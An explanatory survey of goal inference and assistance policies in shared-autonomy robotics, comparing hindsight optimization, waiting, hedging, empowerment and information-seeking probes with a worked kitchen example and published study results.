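If the person is about to reach, the same scores lead to the right decision, because waiting for the reach and then serving has an average cost of 2.0. Even then, the robot can wait slightly too long. The exact calculation for repeated reaches showed that the robot should serve once its belief passes about 0.84. A reach towards the coffee raises the belief in coffee to 0.86, so the robot should serve it, but a robot using the shortcut waits for another reach.

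So hindsight optimization doesn't generally favour either acting or waiting. It leads to harmful early action when a robot could undo its mistake but nobody prompts it to. If a mistake can't be undone, the score includes all the harm it would do, and the robot holds back, sometimes indefinitely. A time limit would keep the robot from waiting indefinitely but wouldn't prevent harmful early action.

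### The defence from continuous input

Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that their system never tries to gather information. They defend this shortcut mainly by arguing that users provide input all the time, so the robot learns the goal without having to seek information. They also cite work in other domains where QMDP did about as well as methods that plan to gather information.

The robot also has to choose actions quickly. According to Javdani's thesis, POMDP solvers that handle continuous motion can take several seconds to choose an action, which would make a robot arm feel unresponsive. With hindsight optimization, his system chooses an action 50 times a second.

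Another argument for hindsight optimization is that it never moves the robot arm just to gather information about the user's goal. To do that, the arm would move to where the user's inputs for different goals differ most, even if the user didn't want to go there. Javdani and colleagues expect users to find this frustrating.

This last argument is a good reason not to probe, but a robot can destroy evidence without probing. A user who would resent the arm moving off course to test them may also resent help that leaves them no chance to signal their goal. The shortcut ignores both effects because its scores no longer include the response model.

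The argument from continuous input depends on how people behave, so a designer can check it. In the grasping and feeding studies, people often stopped giving input while the robot helped, though much of this happened when all the goals needed the same motion. Javdani's more careful version of the argument allows for this. In that version, when several goals share the same best action, the robot takes it and needs no more information. When the best actions differ, the user's input lowers the probability of goals for which that input would be a poor choice, so the robot receives information when it matters.

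When the person and the robot move separately, Javdani assumes that they affect different parts of the world, and concludes that the robot can't use its actions to gather information about the goal. A designer should check this assumption too, because it fails in the kitchen if the tea tin stops the person from reaching.

### What the cost estimate assumes about the user

To calculate Q_g, a planner has to assume something about what the user will do for the rest of the task. Javdani lists four options. The planner can simulate many possible sequences of user inputs, or only the most likely sequence. It can assume that the user finishes the task without help. Or it can assume that the user stops giving input and the robot finishes alone. His experiments with robot arms used this last option.

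This conflicts with the defence. The robot is supposed to learn the goal from the user's continued input, but it calculates costs as if the user has let go of the joystick. The two assumptions are compatible within the formula because a robot that already knows the goal needs no further input. In practice, though, the robot can't learn the goal if the user really has let go.

Javdani chose this estimate because a simple formula often gives the cost directly and it doesn't rely on a model of the user that might be wrong. The estimate also leaves out any effort the user will spend correcting the robot later.

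Without input, Javdani and colleagues' arm moves to the position with the lowest average cost. Suppose the arm is between a tea tin and a coffee tin, with a belief in tea of 0.6. The pull towards the tea is 0.6 and the pull towards the coffee is 0.4, so the arm moves towards the tea with a fifth of its full assistance. Under the cost function in Javdani's thesis, the pull of a tin weakens in proportion to distance once the hand is within δ of it. The arm therefore stops where

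0.6 × d/δ = 0.4

which is two thirds of δ from the tea. At a belief of 0.9 it would stop a ninth of δ away.

This arm's mistakes are easier to correct than the kitchen robot's, because it commits gradually and a user who objects has less to undo. But if a user who wants coffee lets go of the joystick, the arm still ends up beside the tea, with its belief still at 0.6.

A better model of how the user responds doesn't necessarily make the planner account for lost evidence. Javdani's learned response model helps the planner avoid working against the user, but the planner still calculates a cost for each goal as if that goal were known, then averages over the goals. To account for lost evidence, it would have to update its belief after each simulated response and choose its next action from the updated belief. In the kitchen example, looking ahead one step this way would give the exact answer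 because the robot must finish at the next step.

A robot can also learn how much to help by trial and error. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains a network that estimates how likely each goal is and sets how to blend the user's input with the robot's. Because the reward depends on what happens later, this kind of training could teach a robot to hold back, but only if the users in training, real or simulated, stop giving input in the same situations as the people the robot will help.

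### When mistakes disappear as the stakes rise

In *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), Aronson and Admoni formalized the argument from continuous input, showing mathematically that, for a certain kind of user, the shortcut's expected loss shrinks to zero as choosing the right action becomes more important.

The setup has two candidate goals, the first of which is the true one, and a finite set A of actions. Q₁(a) is the value of action a for the true goal, so higher is better. The user is noisily rational with β = 1. The robot updates its belief about the goal from the user's input, then chooses the action with the highest average value over the two goals.

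The *regret* of an action is how much worse it is than the best action for the true goal. R_min is the smallest regret of any action other than the best, and R_max is the largest regret of any action. A high R_min means even the second-best action is much worse than the best. According to the proposition, the expected regret of the robot's action goes to zero as R_min goes to infinity.

The proof first shows that when R_min is large enough, the robot takes the best action whenever the user inputs it. The robot would prefer another action only if, after weighting by the belief, that action's value for the second goal outweighed a loss of at least R_min for the first. This becomes impossible as R_min grows.

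From then on, the robot can go wrong only if the user gives some other input. Under the noisily rational model, the probability of each wrong input falls exponentially as R_min rises. Multiplying the total probability of a wrong input by the largest possible regret gives

expected regret ≤ R_max / (1 + exp(R_min) / (|A| − 1))

where |A| is the number of actions. For example, suppose there are four actions and the worst has twice the regret of the second best. At R_min = 3, the bound is 0.78. At 5 it is 0.20, and at 8 it is 0.016. The bound goes to zero as long as R_max grows more slowly than exponentially with R_min, which is the case if all the values are multiplied by the same factor.

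This result supports the shortcut, but it relies heavily on a model of the user in which people become more accurate as the stakes rise. A person with a tremor may push the joystick the wrong way one time in ten however much it matters. If the robot follows those pushes, its expected regret is at least a tenth of R_min, so it grows with the stakes. Aronson and Admoni note that the guarantee doesn't hold for users who act randomly or by mistake.

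The proof also assumes that the robot receives an input from the user, and that the distribution of inputs depends on the user's goal but not on how the robot is helping. In the kitchen, a similar result would hold only if coffee drinkers objected more reliably the more they cared about coffee. This is less likely when objecting takes a lot of effort.

### Why two axes at a time are not enough

Even a perfectly rational user can leave the robot uncertain about their goal if the interface limits what they can express. In the *modal control* that Aronson and Admoni describe, as in the feeding experiment, the user must switch among three modes to move a robot hand, and each mode controls only two of the hand's six dimensions of motion.

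They illustrate the problem with an example in which a robot moves on a flat surface towards one of two targets. Both are to its right, one higher and one lower. At first, moving right brings the robot closer to either target, so it doesn't need to know which one the user wants. At the end, it has to move straight up or straight down, and the user's push shows which.

In between, the best motion is diagonal, either up and to the right or down and to the right. Suppose the targets are 4 units to the right and 3 units up or down. A robot that knew the goal would travel 5 units in a straight line. If the user can control only one axis at a time, their best input is a push to the right for either target. The robot therefore still considers both targets equally likely, and the upward and downward parts of its assistance cancel out. It helps only with the motion to the right, so it travels 4 units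 right and then 3 up or down, for a total of 7.

The proposition fails here because the user can't give the robot's best action as input. The user is already giving the best input available, so if reaching the target became a hundred times as important, the user would still push to the right and the robot's regret would be a hundred times as large. Aronson and Admoni blame the constraints that the system places on the user, not user error.

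In this example, the evidence arrives late but isn't destroyed, yet the shortcut assumes at every step that it will arrive at the next one. So when the remaining goals need different motions, a designer should also check whether the user's best available input differs between those goals.

### Adding the user's gaze

People often look at an object before they move towards it, so gaze might reveal the goal while the joystick input is still uninformative. Aronson and Admoni tested this with 12 participants, who steered a robot arm to one of two cups. They worked from home because of the COVID-19 pandemic, using a joystick, an eye tracker and live video of the robot.

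The arm started midway between the cups, and the cup handles pointed in different directions. Earlier studies had shown that people usually begin by moving the hand forward and tilting it to face the objects, and these movements were the same for both cups. Meanwhile, a robot that knew the goal could have moved the hand sideways and rolled it to match the goal cup's handle.

Participants practised for about five minutes, did four trials without assistance, and then did four with each of three versions of the assistance, in an order that varied between participants. One version predicted the goal from the joystick, another from gaze, and the third from both. The gaze predictor divided the eye movements into fixations, matched each to the nearest object, and used a statistical model trained on earlier recordings to calculate the probability of each goal. The combined version multiplied the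 probabilities from gaze and joystick, assuming the two were independent for a given goal.

With the joystick, the probability of the correct cup rose smoothly. With gaze, it usually stayed near 0.5 and then jumped to nearly 1 when the participant first looked at a cup. The help that was the same for both cups generally ended after about 20 seconds, so Aronson and Admoni counted gaze predictions before then as early. Of the 47 trials with the combined version, 21 had early gaze predictions, 9 had late ones, and 17 had none.

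Trials with early predictions were shorter than trials with the joystick version (p < 0.008). If the analysis used natural logarithms, the 95% confidence interval means they were between 7% and 45% shorter. Participants also used the joystick for a smaller share of the time (p < 0.02). As the theory predicted, the extra help appeared in the robot's sideways motion, which began earlier. Its forward motion was about the same in all conditions.

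Participants weren't assigned at random to look early, so some of the difference may have another cause. Someone confident about the task might both look at the cup sooner and finish faster. When Aronson and Admoni compared all trials, the combined version was no better than the joystick alone in either the trial measurements or the participants' ratings.

Trials with gaze alone took significantly longer than those with the joystick version (p < 0.002), by between 13% and 80% if the logarithms were natural. In 33 of the 95 trials that used gaze, alone or in combination, participants never looked at either cup in a way that the system could use. When this happened with gaze alone, the robot helped only with the motion that both cups required.

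#### Feedback loops

A wrong gaze prediction was worse than no prediction. If a participant glanced at a cup they didn't want, or the eye tracker made an error, the robot moved towards the wrong cup. The participant then tried to steer away and watched the hand and the wrong cup to avoid a collision. The predictor counted those looks as further evidence that the participant wanted that cup, so the robot pulled towards it more strongly.

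This is a form of the feedback error described earlier, in which the robot's motion affects its belief through the person's gaze. A predictor that accounted for the motion would give these looks little weight, because anyone steering away from the cup has to look at it.

Participants found the loop nearly impossible to correct. When predictions came only from gaze, even pushing the joystick fully towards the other cup didn't help. Some called the robot "adversarial", and some changed their own goal to "accept its whimsy ways".

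In these trials, the participants kept supplying both gaze and joystick input, so the defence based on continuous input seemed to apply. But the robot ignored the joystick when inferring the goal and misread the gaze. It became certain, as hindsight optimization assumes it will, but of the wrong goal. Some people then adopted that goal, so their later behaviour no longer showed the robot's mistake.

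Eight of the 12 participants didn't notice the robot responding to their gaze in any condition, and only one identified both conditions that used gaze. This suggests that most of them were looking around naturally and wouldn't have known how to stop a loop by looking elsewhere.

Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze for an initial prediction and ignoring it once the joystick input distinguishes between the goals. This would help with loops that start from a stray glance, as long as the user can still give clear joystick input after the robot starts moving.

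### A checklist for using the shortcut

A designer can reasonably use hindsight optimization if the following conditions hold:

- People who receive the wrong help show it often enough. In the kitchen, this means that more than 62.5% of coffee drinkers correct the robot.
- The person can give different inputs wherever the remaining goals need different motions. The designer should check this separately for each control mode.
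- The belief update allows for the ways in which the robot's help changes the person's input.
- The input is reliable where a mistake would be serious. For a user whose errors come from a tremor or a poor sensor, higher stakes won't make the input more accurate.
- The person's goal is on the robot's list. Fu and colleagues call the choice of candidate goals critical for shared autonomy.
- The best action stays the same after the designer adds the expected cost of mistakes that nobody corrects. In the kitchen, this adds 3.2(1 − q) to the score for starting and 1.0 to the score for waiting. At q = 0.5, starting rises from 0.8 to 2.4 and waiting from 1.0 to 2.0, so the robot should wait even though the shortcut tells it to start.
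- Waiting has a limit. If several steps pass without evidence, the robot should compare its options on the assumption that no more will come, or ask the person.

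## Choosing help that leaves the goal open

In the calculations so far, the kitchen robot could only start on the tea or stand still. A robot could also fill the kettle, go to a cupboard without taking anything out, put both tins on the counter, or wait for an order. These options differ in how much delay they cause and how much evidence of the goal the person can still give.

### Waiting for a confident prediction

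A predict-then-act robot receives all the evidence that an unaided person would give, but it has to wait for it. With a threshold of 0.8, the kitchen robot waits for one reach and then follows it, at an average cost of 2.0. With a threshold of 0.9, one reach towards the coffee is not enough, because it raises the robot's belief in coffee only to 0.86. The robot then waits 1.56 steps on average and serves five wrong drinks in 100 mornings instead of ten. The average cost rises to 2.07 because the extra delay slightly outweighs the fall in mistakes.

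The delay does most harm when the hardest part of the task comes first, as it did in the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues. They recruited 23 able-bodied people, aged 19 to 59, and analysed the results of 22. Participants had to get the fork above one of three bites of food, which the robot then speared and served. After five minutes of practice, they made five attempts with each of four control methods. Blend and policy came from the grasping study. Blend helps only once it has predicted the goal with enough confidence, while policy helps from the start. The other two were direct control, which gave no help, and autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite and positioned the fork itself.

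The policy method had the highest average success rate, significantly above direct control (p = 0.021) and only just significantly above blend (p = 0.0498). It was also faster than both (p < 0.001) and needed fewer mode switches and less joystick movement. Autonomy was faster still, but its success rate was slightly, though not significantly, lower than the policy method's. Blend reduced joystick movement compared with direct control, but didn't significantly improve success, time or the number of mode switches.

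Attempts with the policy method lasted 18.5 seconds on average, while blend took an average of 29.4 seconds just to reach its threshold. The fork had to point downwards before it could approach the food, and turning it took several mode switches. With blend, people had to turn the fork without help. One participant said that "most of the hard work was done by me".

Participants felt less in control with each increase in autonomy, but they still ranked the policy method above blend (p = 0.006). No other pair of methods differed significantly in the ranking. Late help, which blend gives, is more acceptable when the difficult part of the task comes late. People had leaned towards blend in the earlier grasping study, where the hand needed little turning until it was near the object.

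Blend's confidence depended only on distance, so it couldn't start helping until the fork was close, even if the joystick inputs had already clearly pointed to one bite. The 29.4 seconds therefore doesn't measure how long the evidence took to arrive, and a predictor based on those inputs might have started sooner. The study is good evidence against Blend's distance threshold, but weaker evidence against waiting in general.

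### Moving towards several goals

A hedged action makes progress towards several candidate goals at once. Whether such an action exists can depend on where the robot is. Javdani and colleagues give the example of a hand directly between two objects. Any movement towards one is a movement away from the other, so if both are equally likely, the robot can't help. If the hand starts further back, moving forward brings it closer to both, so the robot can help without knowing which one the person wants.

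Suppose a tea tin and a coffee tin stand 60 cm apart, and the hand is 40 cm in front of the point midway between them, so each tin is 50 cm away. The robot averages the directions to the two tins, weighted by its belief in each. If p is its belief in tea, the hand at first moves sideways towards the tea at 0.6 × (2p − 1) of full speed, and forward at 0.8 of full speed for any p. At p = 0.5 it goes straight ahead, and at p = 0.6 it also drifts towards the tea at 0.12 of full speed.

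This drift can turn a hedge into a commitment. Let θ be the angle between the directions to the two tins, as seen from the hand. The hand approaches the coffee at a speed of

(1 − p) + p cos θ

The movement helps with both goals while this is positive, but once it is negative, the robot is moving the hand toward the tea and away from the coffee. The sign changes when cos θ = −(1 − p)/p, which is at 132 degrees for a belief of 0.6 and 96 degrees for a belief of 0.9. If the tins are less than 90 degrees apart, the movement brings the hand closer to both at any belief.

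Suppose the person lets go of the joystick while the belief in tea is 0.6. The angle widens as the hand moves forward, and passes 132 degrees when the hand is about 13 cm short of the line between the tins. By then the coffee is 38 cm away instead of 50, so the movement has helped even if the person wants coffee. If the robot carries on to the tea, it ends up 60 cm from the coffee, further away than when it started, even though its belief in tea is still only 0.6.

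The robot should therefore stop at that point unless it has decided that committing is worth the risk. Stopping there also makes the person's next input more informative, since the two goals now need very different movements. A controller that only minimizes average cost has no such stopping point, because it does not distinguish the last stretch towards the tea from the help that came before.

#### Hedging in a shared workspace

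When a person and a robot do separate jobs, hedging means choosing a job that fits several things the person might do next. In the gift-wrapping study by Javdani and colleagues, for example, if the person seemed to be reaching for one of two boxes, the robot could start stamping either of the other boxes without knowing which of the two the person wanted.

The study recruited 28 people and analysed the results of 26. It compared this policy with a predict-then-act robot and one that stamped the boxes in a fixed random order:

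| Method | Robot's time | Time for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 46.4 s | 58.6 s |
| Predict-then-act | 56.7 s | 60.6 s |
| Policy | 64.6 s | 65.9 s |

The policy method was significantly slower overall than either alternative, but it had none of the near-collisions described earlier, which took up 0.44% of the time with the predict-then-act robot (p = 0.027). People were also idle for less time with the policy method than with the fixed order (0.46 seconds against 1.62, p = 0.048). The time they took to finish their own part didn't differ significantly between methods.

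Much of the slowdown came from how the robot planned its movements. The predict-then-act robot could use an optimized motion planner once it chose a box, while the policy method kept replanning as its belief changed. A better planner might reduce the slowdown. The study doesn't test whether hedging preserves evidence when people would otherwise stop providing it, because the participants had to keep tying ribbons whatever the robot did.

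### Doing the work that every goal needs

Filling the kettle is a simpler hedge. If it takes as long as waiting for the person to reach, the robot can observe the reach without delaying the drink, and the average loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0. Starting on the tea immediately is then better only if more than 94% of coffee drinkers would correct the robot, compared with 62.5% without the kettle.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) gives a similar example. A robot has to bake a pie for someone who is out and can't answer questions. It doesn't know which filling the person wants, but it can make the crust and ask about the filling later. This kind of assistant asks only when the answer would change what it does. Asking before making the crust would gain nothing if the person can answer just as easily afterwards.

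Even shared work can keep a person from revealing their goal. Someone who sees the robot filling the kettle may assume that it will do everything and sit down. Suppose a share r of people stop reaching for this reason, whichever drink they want. For them, the robot has to serve tea with a belief of only 0.6 that they want it, for an expected loss of 4.0, so the average loss becomes 1 + 3r. Filling the kettle is still better than standing idle as long as r is below one third. Above that, the robot would do better to wait for the reach and then fill the kettle.

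An existing predict-then-act system can gain much of this benefit with a small change, by applying its threshold to actions instead of goals. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to tea and 0.4 to coffee, neither goal passes a threshold of 0.8. But both drinks need the kettle, so filling it is useful with probability 1 and the robot can do it immediately. The tea tin is useful with probability 0.6, so it has to stay in the cupboard. For this to work, the system has to add up the probabilities of all the goals that need an action. If it considered only the most likely goal, it would give filling the kettle a probability of 0.6 and wait.

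### Partial help that the robot can undo

A robot can also prepare for the most likely goal but wait for the person's command before taking the last step. Newman and colleagues describe a serving robot by Huang and Mutlu that makes smoothies. It predicts which fruit the customer will ask for next and moves closer to it, but doesn't grasp it until the customer gives the command. If the prediction is wrong, the robot has to move somewhere else, but it has nothing to put back.

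In the kitchen, the robot could go to the tea cupboard and wait there. Suppose this saves half the usual delay, and going to the coffee cupboard instead adds 0.5. Let k be the effort of giving an order, on the same scale, and assume that orders are always clear. The average total of delay and effort is then 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + k, or 0.7 + k. This is better than waiting for a reach if k is less than 1.3.

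Requiring the person's order before the last step matters more than making the robot's movement easy to reverse, because the order shows what the person chose. A robot can put a tea tin back in seconds, but the person may already have sat down, so the robot may never see what they would have reached for. If it treats their silence as permission to continue, it has committed to tea, even if it could easily have turned back.

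This puts a burden on the person, though, and k may be large for somebody who finds speech or joystick control difficult. The robot's position can also suggest an answer, as the arm's movement did for some participants in the candy study. Waiting at a neutral point between the cupboards would avoid that hint, but might save less time.

### Helping only on request

A robot that does nothing until asked leaves the person free to act as they would alone. *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016) measured the drawbacks of this approach. Eighteen people arranged objects on a tray with a two-armed robot that followed one of three rules. Under the first rule, the robot acted only when the person said "Robot, can you help me?" Under the second, called reactive, it stepped in when the next stage of the task took longer than expected.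 Under the third, called proactive, it acted whenever it could do something useful without getting in the person's way.

People were idle for longer with the robot that waited for a request than with the proactive robot in both kinds of task. They also took longer to finish (p < 0.05), although for one kind of task the overall comparison of completion times among the three robots wasn't significant. People who could decide when the robot acted gave it about half the work, roughly the same share that the proactive robot did. The reactive robot did little more than the one move in each task that only a robot could make.

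Thirteen of the 18 participants liked the proactive robot best, four preferred making requests, and one preferred the reactive robot. Fourteen liked the reactive robot least, and some called it "lazy" or "hesitant". One participant worked more slowly to give the reactive robot time to help. So a robot that waits for signs of difficulty can also change the behaviour it is watching, and may mistake a polite delay for a need for help.

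These results strongly favour early help, but the robot was given the task in advance. Its moves always served the person's goal, so waiting for evidence of that goal had no benefit. A designer can use the study to estimate how much is lost by delaying help, but not to conclude that a robot should act early when the goal is uncertain.

The robot also learned from the request when to help, but not what to do. In the kitchen, a tea drinker and a coffee drinker are equally likely to ask "can you help me?", so the request would leave the belief at 0.6. Baraglia and colleagues suggest that people should be able to ask for particular actions. A request like "get the coffee" would immediately reveal the person's goal.

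### Giving the person more options

The policies so far need a list of candidate goals, or an order. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose an assistant that uses neither. It tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens. For a situation s, this is

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

A person's empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S), the mutual information between a sequence of their actions, A, and the state that results, S. Mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different end states the person can reach in a given number of steps.

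Suppose the only end states that count are having tea and having coffee. If the person can reach both tins, their empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the robot blocks the coffee cupboard, their empowerment falls to 0 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment would keep both cupboards clear, and might put both tins on the counter. The person then has to choose one, which also shows the robot what they want.

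Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid. Blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal square, and the assistant could move the blocks. In one layout, the person started in the centre with a block on each side:

| Assistant | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
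| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither of them true | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The goal-inferring assistant's failures show how evidence is lost. The assistant sometimes moved a block onto the true goal. The person then went to the square beside it and waited, because no further move could bring them closer. The assistant received no more evidence, so it left the block there until the trial ended. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment would have removed the block, so Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment.

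Empowerment avoided these failures but took 4.80 steps, compared with 2.57 for goal inference with a short, correct list of possible goals. It removes obstacles and leaves the person to do the task. That suits someone who wants to stay active, but it is little use to someone who can't physically do the task, such as a person who can't lift a tin out of an open cupboard.

Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot that couldn't see the site adjusted the player's controls. Players landed successfully in 17% of attempts with an ordinary copilot and in 33% with one whose reward included a bonus for keeping the craft controllable (p < 0.0001). The bonus was a rough estimate of empowerment, based on how widely the craft's position varied across ten randomly simulated futures.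 The copilot's reward still depended on landing at the right site, so the experiment tested empowerment as an addition to ordinary training.

If the bonus for keeping options open was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing means giving up most options, so keeping them open interfered with the player's goal. A kitchen robot could make the same mistake by refusing to put the coffee away after the person has chosen tea.

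NeurIPS accepted *AvE* in 2020 but noted in its meta-review that the test domains were simple and that the method made restrictive assumptions about noise. Exact empowerment is also slow to calculate. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) addresses this with learned representations that estimate a similar quantity. It reports that the method scales to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that is still far from a real kitchen with a robot arm.

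### What current proactive robots do

Recent systems still rely heavily on thresholds, including the joystick assistant by Fu, Xu and colleagues. Patel and Chernova find a similar pattern in household robots that act without being given a goal. Some infer the person's current goal and help once they are confident of it, which can leave no time to act when there are many possible goals. Others learn the person's routines and carry out the actions they predict, without inferring a goal.

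Patel and Chernova's own system, GAP, does both. It keeps many hypotheses about what the person is doing, predicts later goals from past routines, and applies its confidence threshold to individual object placements. If the person undoes a placement, GAP sharply lowers the weight of the hypotheses that supported it and avoids repeating it for a while. It also learns which placements people tend to build on.

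With a simulated user that adapted to the robot, GAP saved 17.7% of the user's actions, after subtracting those needed to undo its mistakes. A robot that knew the future saved 44.4%. GAP was right in 62% of its actions when helping with the current goal and 53% when preparing for a later one. So it often acts wrongly and depends on the user to correct it. In the simulation, a language model judged nearly every robot action that didn't match the user's own next move. A real person may not notice a misplaced bowl, or may decide that moving it isn't worth the trouble.

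### Choosing among the policies

We can use the kitchen example to compare these policies on one scale. As before, q is the share of coffee drinkers who correct a wrong start, and we assume that tea drinkers never object.

| Policy | Delay | Evidence that can still arrive | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start on the tea | None | Corrections | 4 − 3.2q |
| Wait for a reach | One step | The reach | 2.0 |
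| Fill the kettle and watch for a reach | None | The reach, unless the person sits down | 1 + 3r |
| Go to the tea cupboard and wait for an order | Half a step | The order | 0.7 + k |
| Do nothing until ordered | One step | The order | 1 + k |
| Put both tins out | One step for the second tin | The person's choice of tin | 1 + k, where k is the effort of choosing |

The robot can also combine policies. If it fills the kettle while waiting for an order, and the order comes by the time the kettle is full, the only loss is k. For most people, this would be the option with the smallest loss here. If the person struggles to give orders, the robot does better to fill the kettle and watch what they reach for.

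A designer can turn this into a rule:

1. List the goals that are still likely enough to matter. If a wrong drink costs 10 and a step of waiting costs 1, a drink with a probability below 0.1 isn't worth waiting for.
2. Take any useful action that doesn't raise the remaining cost for any of these goals, provided that people keep showing what they want while the robot does it.
3. When every useful action left would set back one of the goals, stop. Wait if evidence is likely to arrive soon and is worth the delay.
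4. If it isn't likely to arrive, prepare for the likeliest goal in a way that is easy to undo, and require an order before finishing. Where giving an order takes too much effort, choose the action with the lowest expected cost, including the mistakes that nobody will correct.
5. If the person's goal may not be on the list, or they have stopped beside something the robot moved, clear the way and give them back their options before making another guess.

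## Moving or asking so that the person reveals the goal

Suppose the person often just stands in the kitchen. If the robot waits, only 20% of people reach for a cupboard, and if it starts on the tea, only 10% of coffee drinkers object. With the same penalties as before, the average penalty is 4.4 if the robot waits one step and 3.68 if it starts on the tea. Serving tea with no evidence has an average penalty of 4.0, so waiting is worse and starting on the tea is only slightly better.

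The robot could instead put an empty mug in front of the person and step back, so that the person's obvious next move is to fetch something to put in it. If this takes one step and prompts 90% of people to reach for something, the average cost falls to 2.3. Placing the mug is better than starting on the tea if more than 44% of people respond.

A *probe* is an action the robot chooses partly for what the person's response will reveal. Hindsight optimization never chooses an action for this reason, because it assumes the robot is about to learn the goal anyway.

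### Critical decision points

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, by Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, describes how a robot can find such opportunities in a task with many steps. A *critical decision point* is a situation in which people with different goals would take different next actions. To find one, the robot needs a bank of policies for each goal, containing plausible ways to pursue it, such as different orders for adding ingredients. Averaging the policies for goal i gives π_i, the probability of each next action by someone with that goal, in situation s and after history H. The *disagreement score* adds up the differences between goals:

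M(s, H) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

The sum runs over every pair of goals i and j. D can be any symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. One choice is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 if people with either goal would behave identically, and 1 if they would never take the same action. With this measure, four goals that call for four different moves score 6, because each of the six pairs contributes 1. If all four call for the same move, the score is 0.

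An example simplified from the paper shows how the robot can raise this score. Oatmeal and parfait both need oats and a spoon, but only oatmeal needs salt and only parfait needs sugar. The person has fetched the oats, and the robot assigns equal probability to the two dishes. The person will next fetch a random item that their dish still needs.

| Robot's move | Person's next move for oatmeal | Person's next move for parfait | Disagreement | Chance that the robot then guesses correctly |
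|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Spoon or salt | Spoon or sugar | 0.5 | 75% |
| Fetches the salt | Spoon | Spoon or sugar | 0.5 | 75% |
| Fetches the spoon | Salt | Sugar | 1 | 100% |

Fetching the salt is no more informative than doing nothing, and half the time the salt isn't needed. Fetching the spoon completes the last step the two dishes share, so the person can only make progress by showing which dish they want. The spoon is useful for both dishes, so fetching it doesn't delay the meal.

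To find such moves, the robot builds a tree of possible futures in which its own actions alternate with the person's likely responses. It scores the end of each branch by

J = λ₁ × (task cost) − λ₂ × M

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of progress and information. The robot takes the first step on the branch with the lowest J, watches what the person does, and plans again. As printed, the paper's formula adds M instead of subtracting it and then picks the lowest total, which would steer the robot away from informative situations. The surrounding text describes the opposite aim, so a designer should subtract the score.

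M also doesn't depend on the robot's belief. With 30 recipes, it sums over 435 pairs, including pairs of recipes the robot has already ruled out. For their cooking experiments, Ghose and colleagues used a different measure of information, which compares the belief based on the person's actions so far with the belief that a possible future sequence of actions would produce. Instead of using a task cost, they scored each sequence by how many of the known ways of cooking would include it.

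### Cooking with a robot that doesn't know the recipe

In the simulation, a person and a robot took turns to cook one of 30 meals, such as a stew, a salad or a smoothie. Only the person knew which one. The robot looked four moves ahead and considered the five most likely actions at each move. It estimated the goal with a neural network trained on 10,000 sample sequences per recipe. The network identified the right recipe for 84% of sequences outside its training data.

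Ghose and colleagues compared their planner with three others. *Information gain maximization* chooses actions that should change the robot's belief as much as possible, with some reward for serving the most likely goal. *Bayesian Delegation* updates its belief from the person's actions and helps with the most likely goal. The third, an earlier version of critical decision points, ignores the history of the interaction. A meal took 18.7 steps on average when neither partner wasted any. The table gives the extra steps, including those in two demonstrations with a real robot arm.

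| Method | Simulation, average | Real robot, kale and tomato smoothie | Real robot, nut and chocolate parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain maximization | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

With the full method, the robot made its last wrong guess about halfway through the meal, earlier than with any other method. The other methods often committed to something specific too soon. During the smoothie demonstration, for example, information gain maximization fetched an onion, and Bayesian Delegation poured tomato into the pan instead of the blender.

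Ghose and colleagues tested the two parts of their score separately. A robot that only chose widely useful actions predicted the goal well but took many unnecessary steps, while one that only tried to change its belief wasted fewer steps but predicted the goal poorly. Much of the information about the goal therefore seems to have come from doing the shared work first, which leaves the person with the steps that distinguish one recipe from another.

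The simulation probably overstates the advantage. The simulated people followed the same recipe models that generated the training data, and they never made mistakes. Bayesian Delegation looked only two moves ahead, and Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it because its original version lets both partners act at once. More importantly, neither partner could choose to wait, so the experiment can't show whether the method works on people who stop acting and let the robot carry on.

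In the two physical demonstrations, one of the researchers played the person and described each action aloud so the robot could register it. These demonstrations show that the method can run on a real arm, but not how an ordinary user would respond to it.

The paper also describes a game of hide-and-seek in which a robot seeker can destroy evidence by approaching the hider. The hider follows a secret route but makes a standard evasive move whenever it sees the seeker. A seeker that only chases the hider keeps triggering this move, which reveals nothing about the route. The critical-decision-point seeker shows itself briefly to push the hider towards an informative spot, then moves out of sight and watches where the hider goes. With real robots and a researcher controlling the hider, this seeker took 27 steps on average to catch it, compared with about 51 for the seeker that chased.

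### When the goal changes halfway

The planner assumes that the person wants the same dish throughout. Suppose someone fetches oats and salt for oatmeal, then decides on a parfait and fetches sugar. The robot has to explain all three items with one dish. Neither dish uses both salt and sugar, so both end up with a probability of zero and Bayes' rule no longer gives an answer. If the model allows for mistakes, the robot treats either the salt or the sugar as one and returns to about even odds between the two dishes. With a longer list of recipes, the robot could settle on a third dish that uses all three ingredients.

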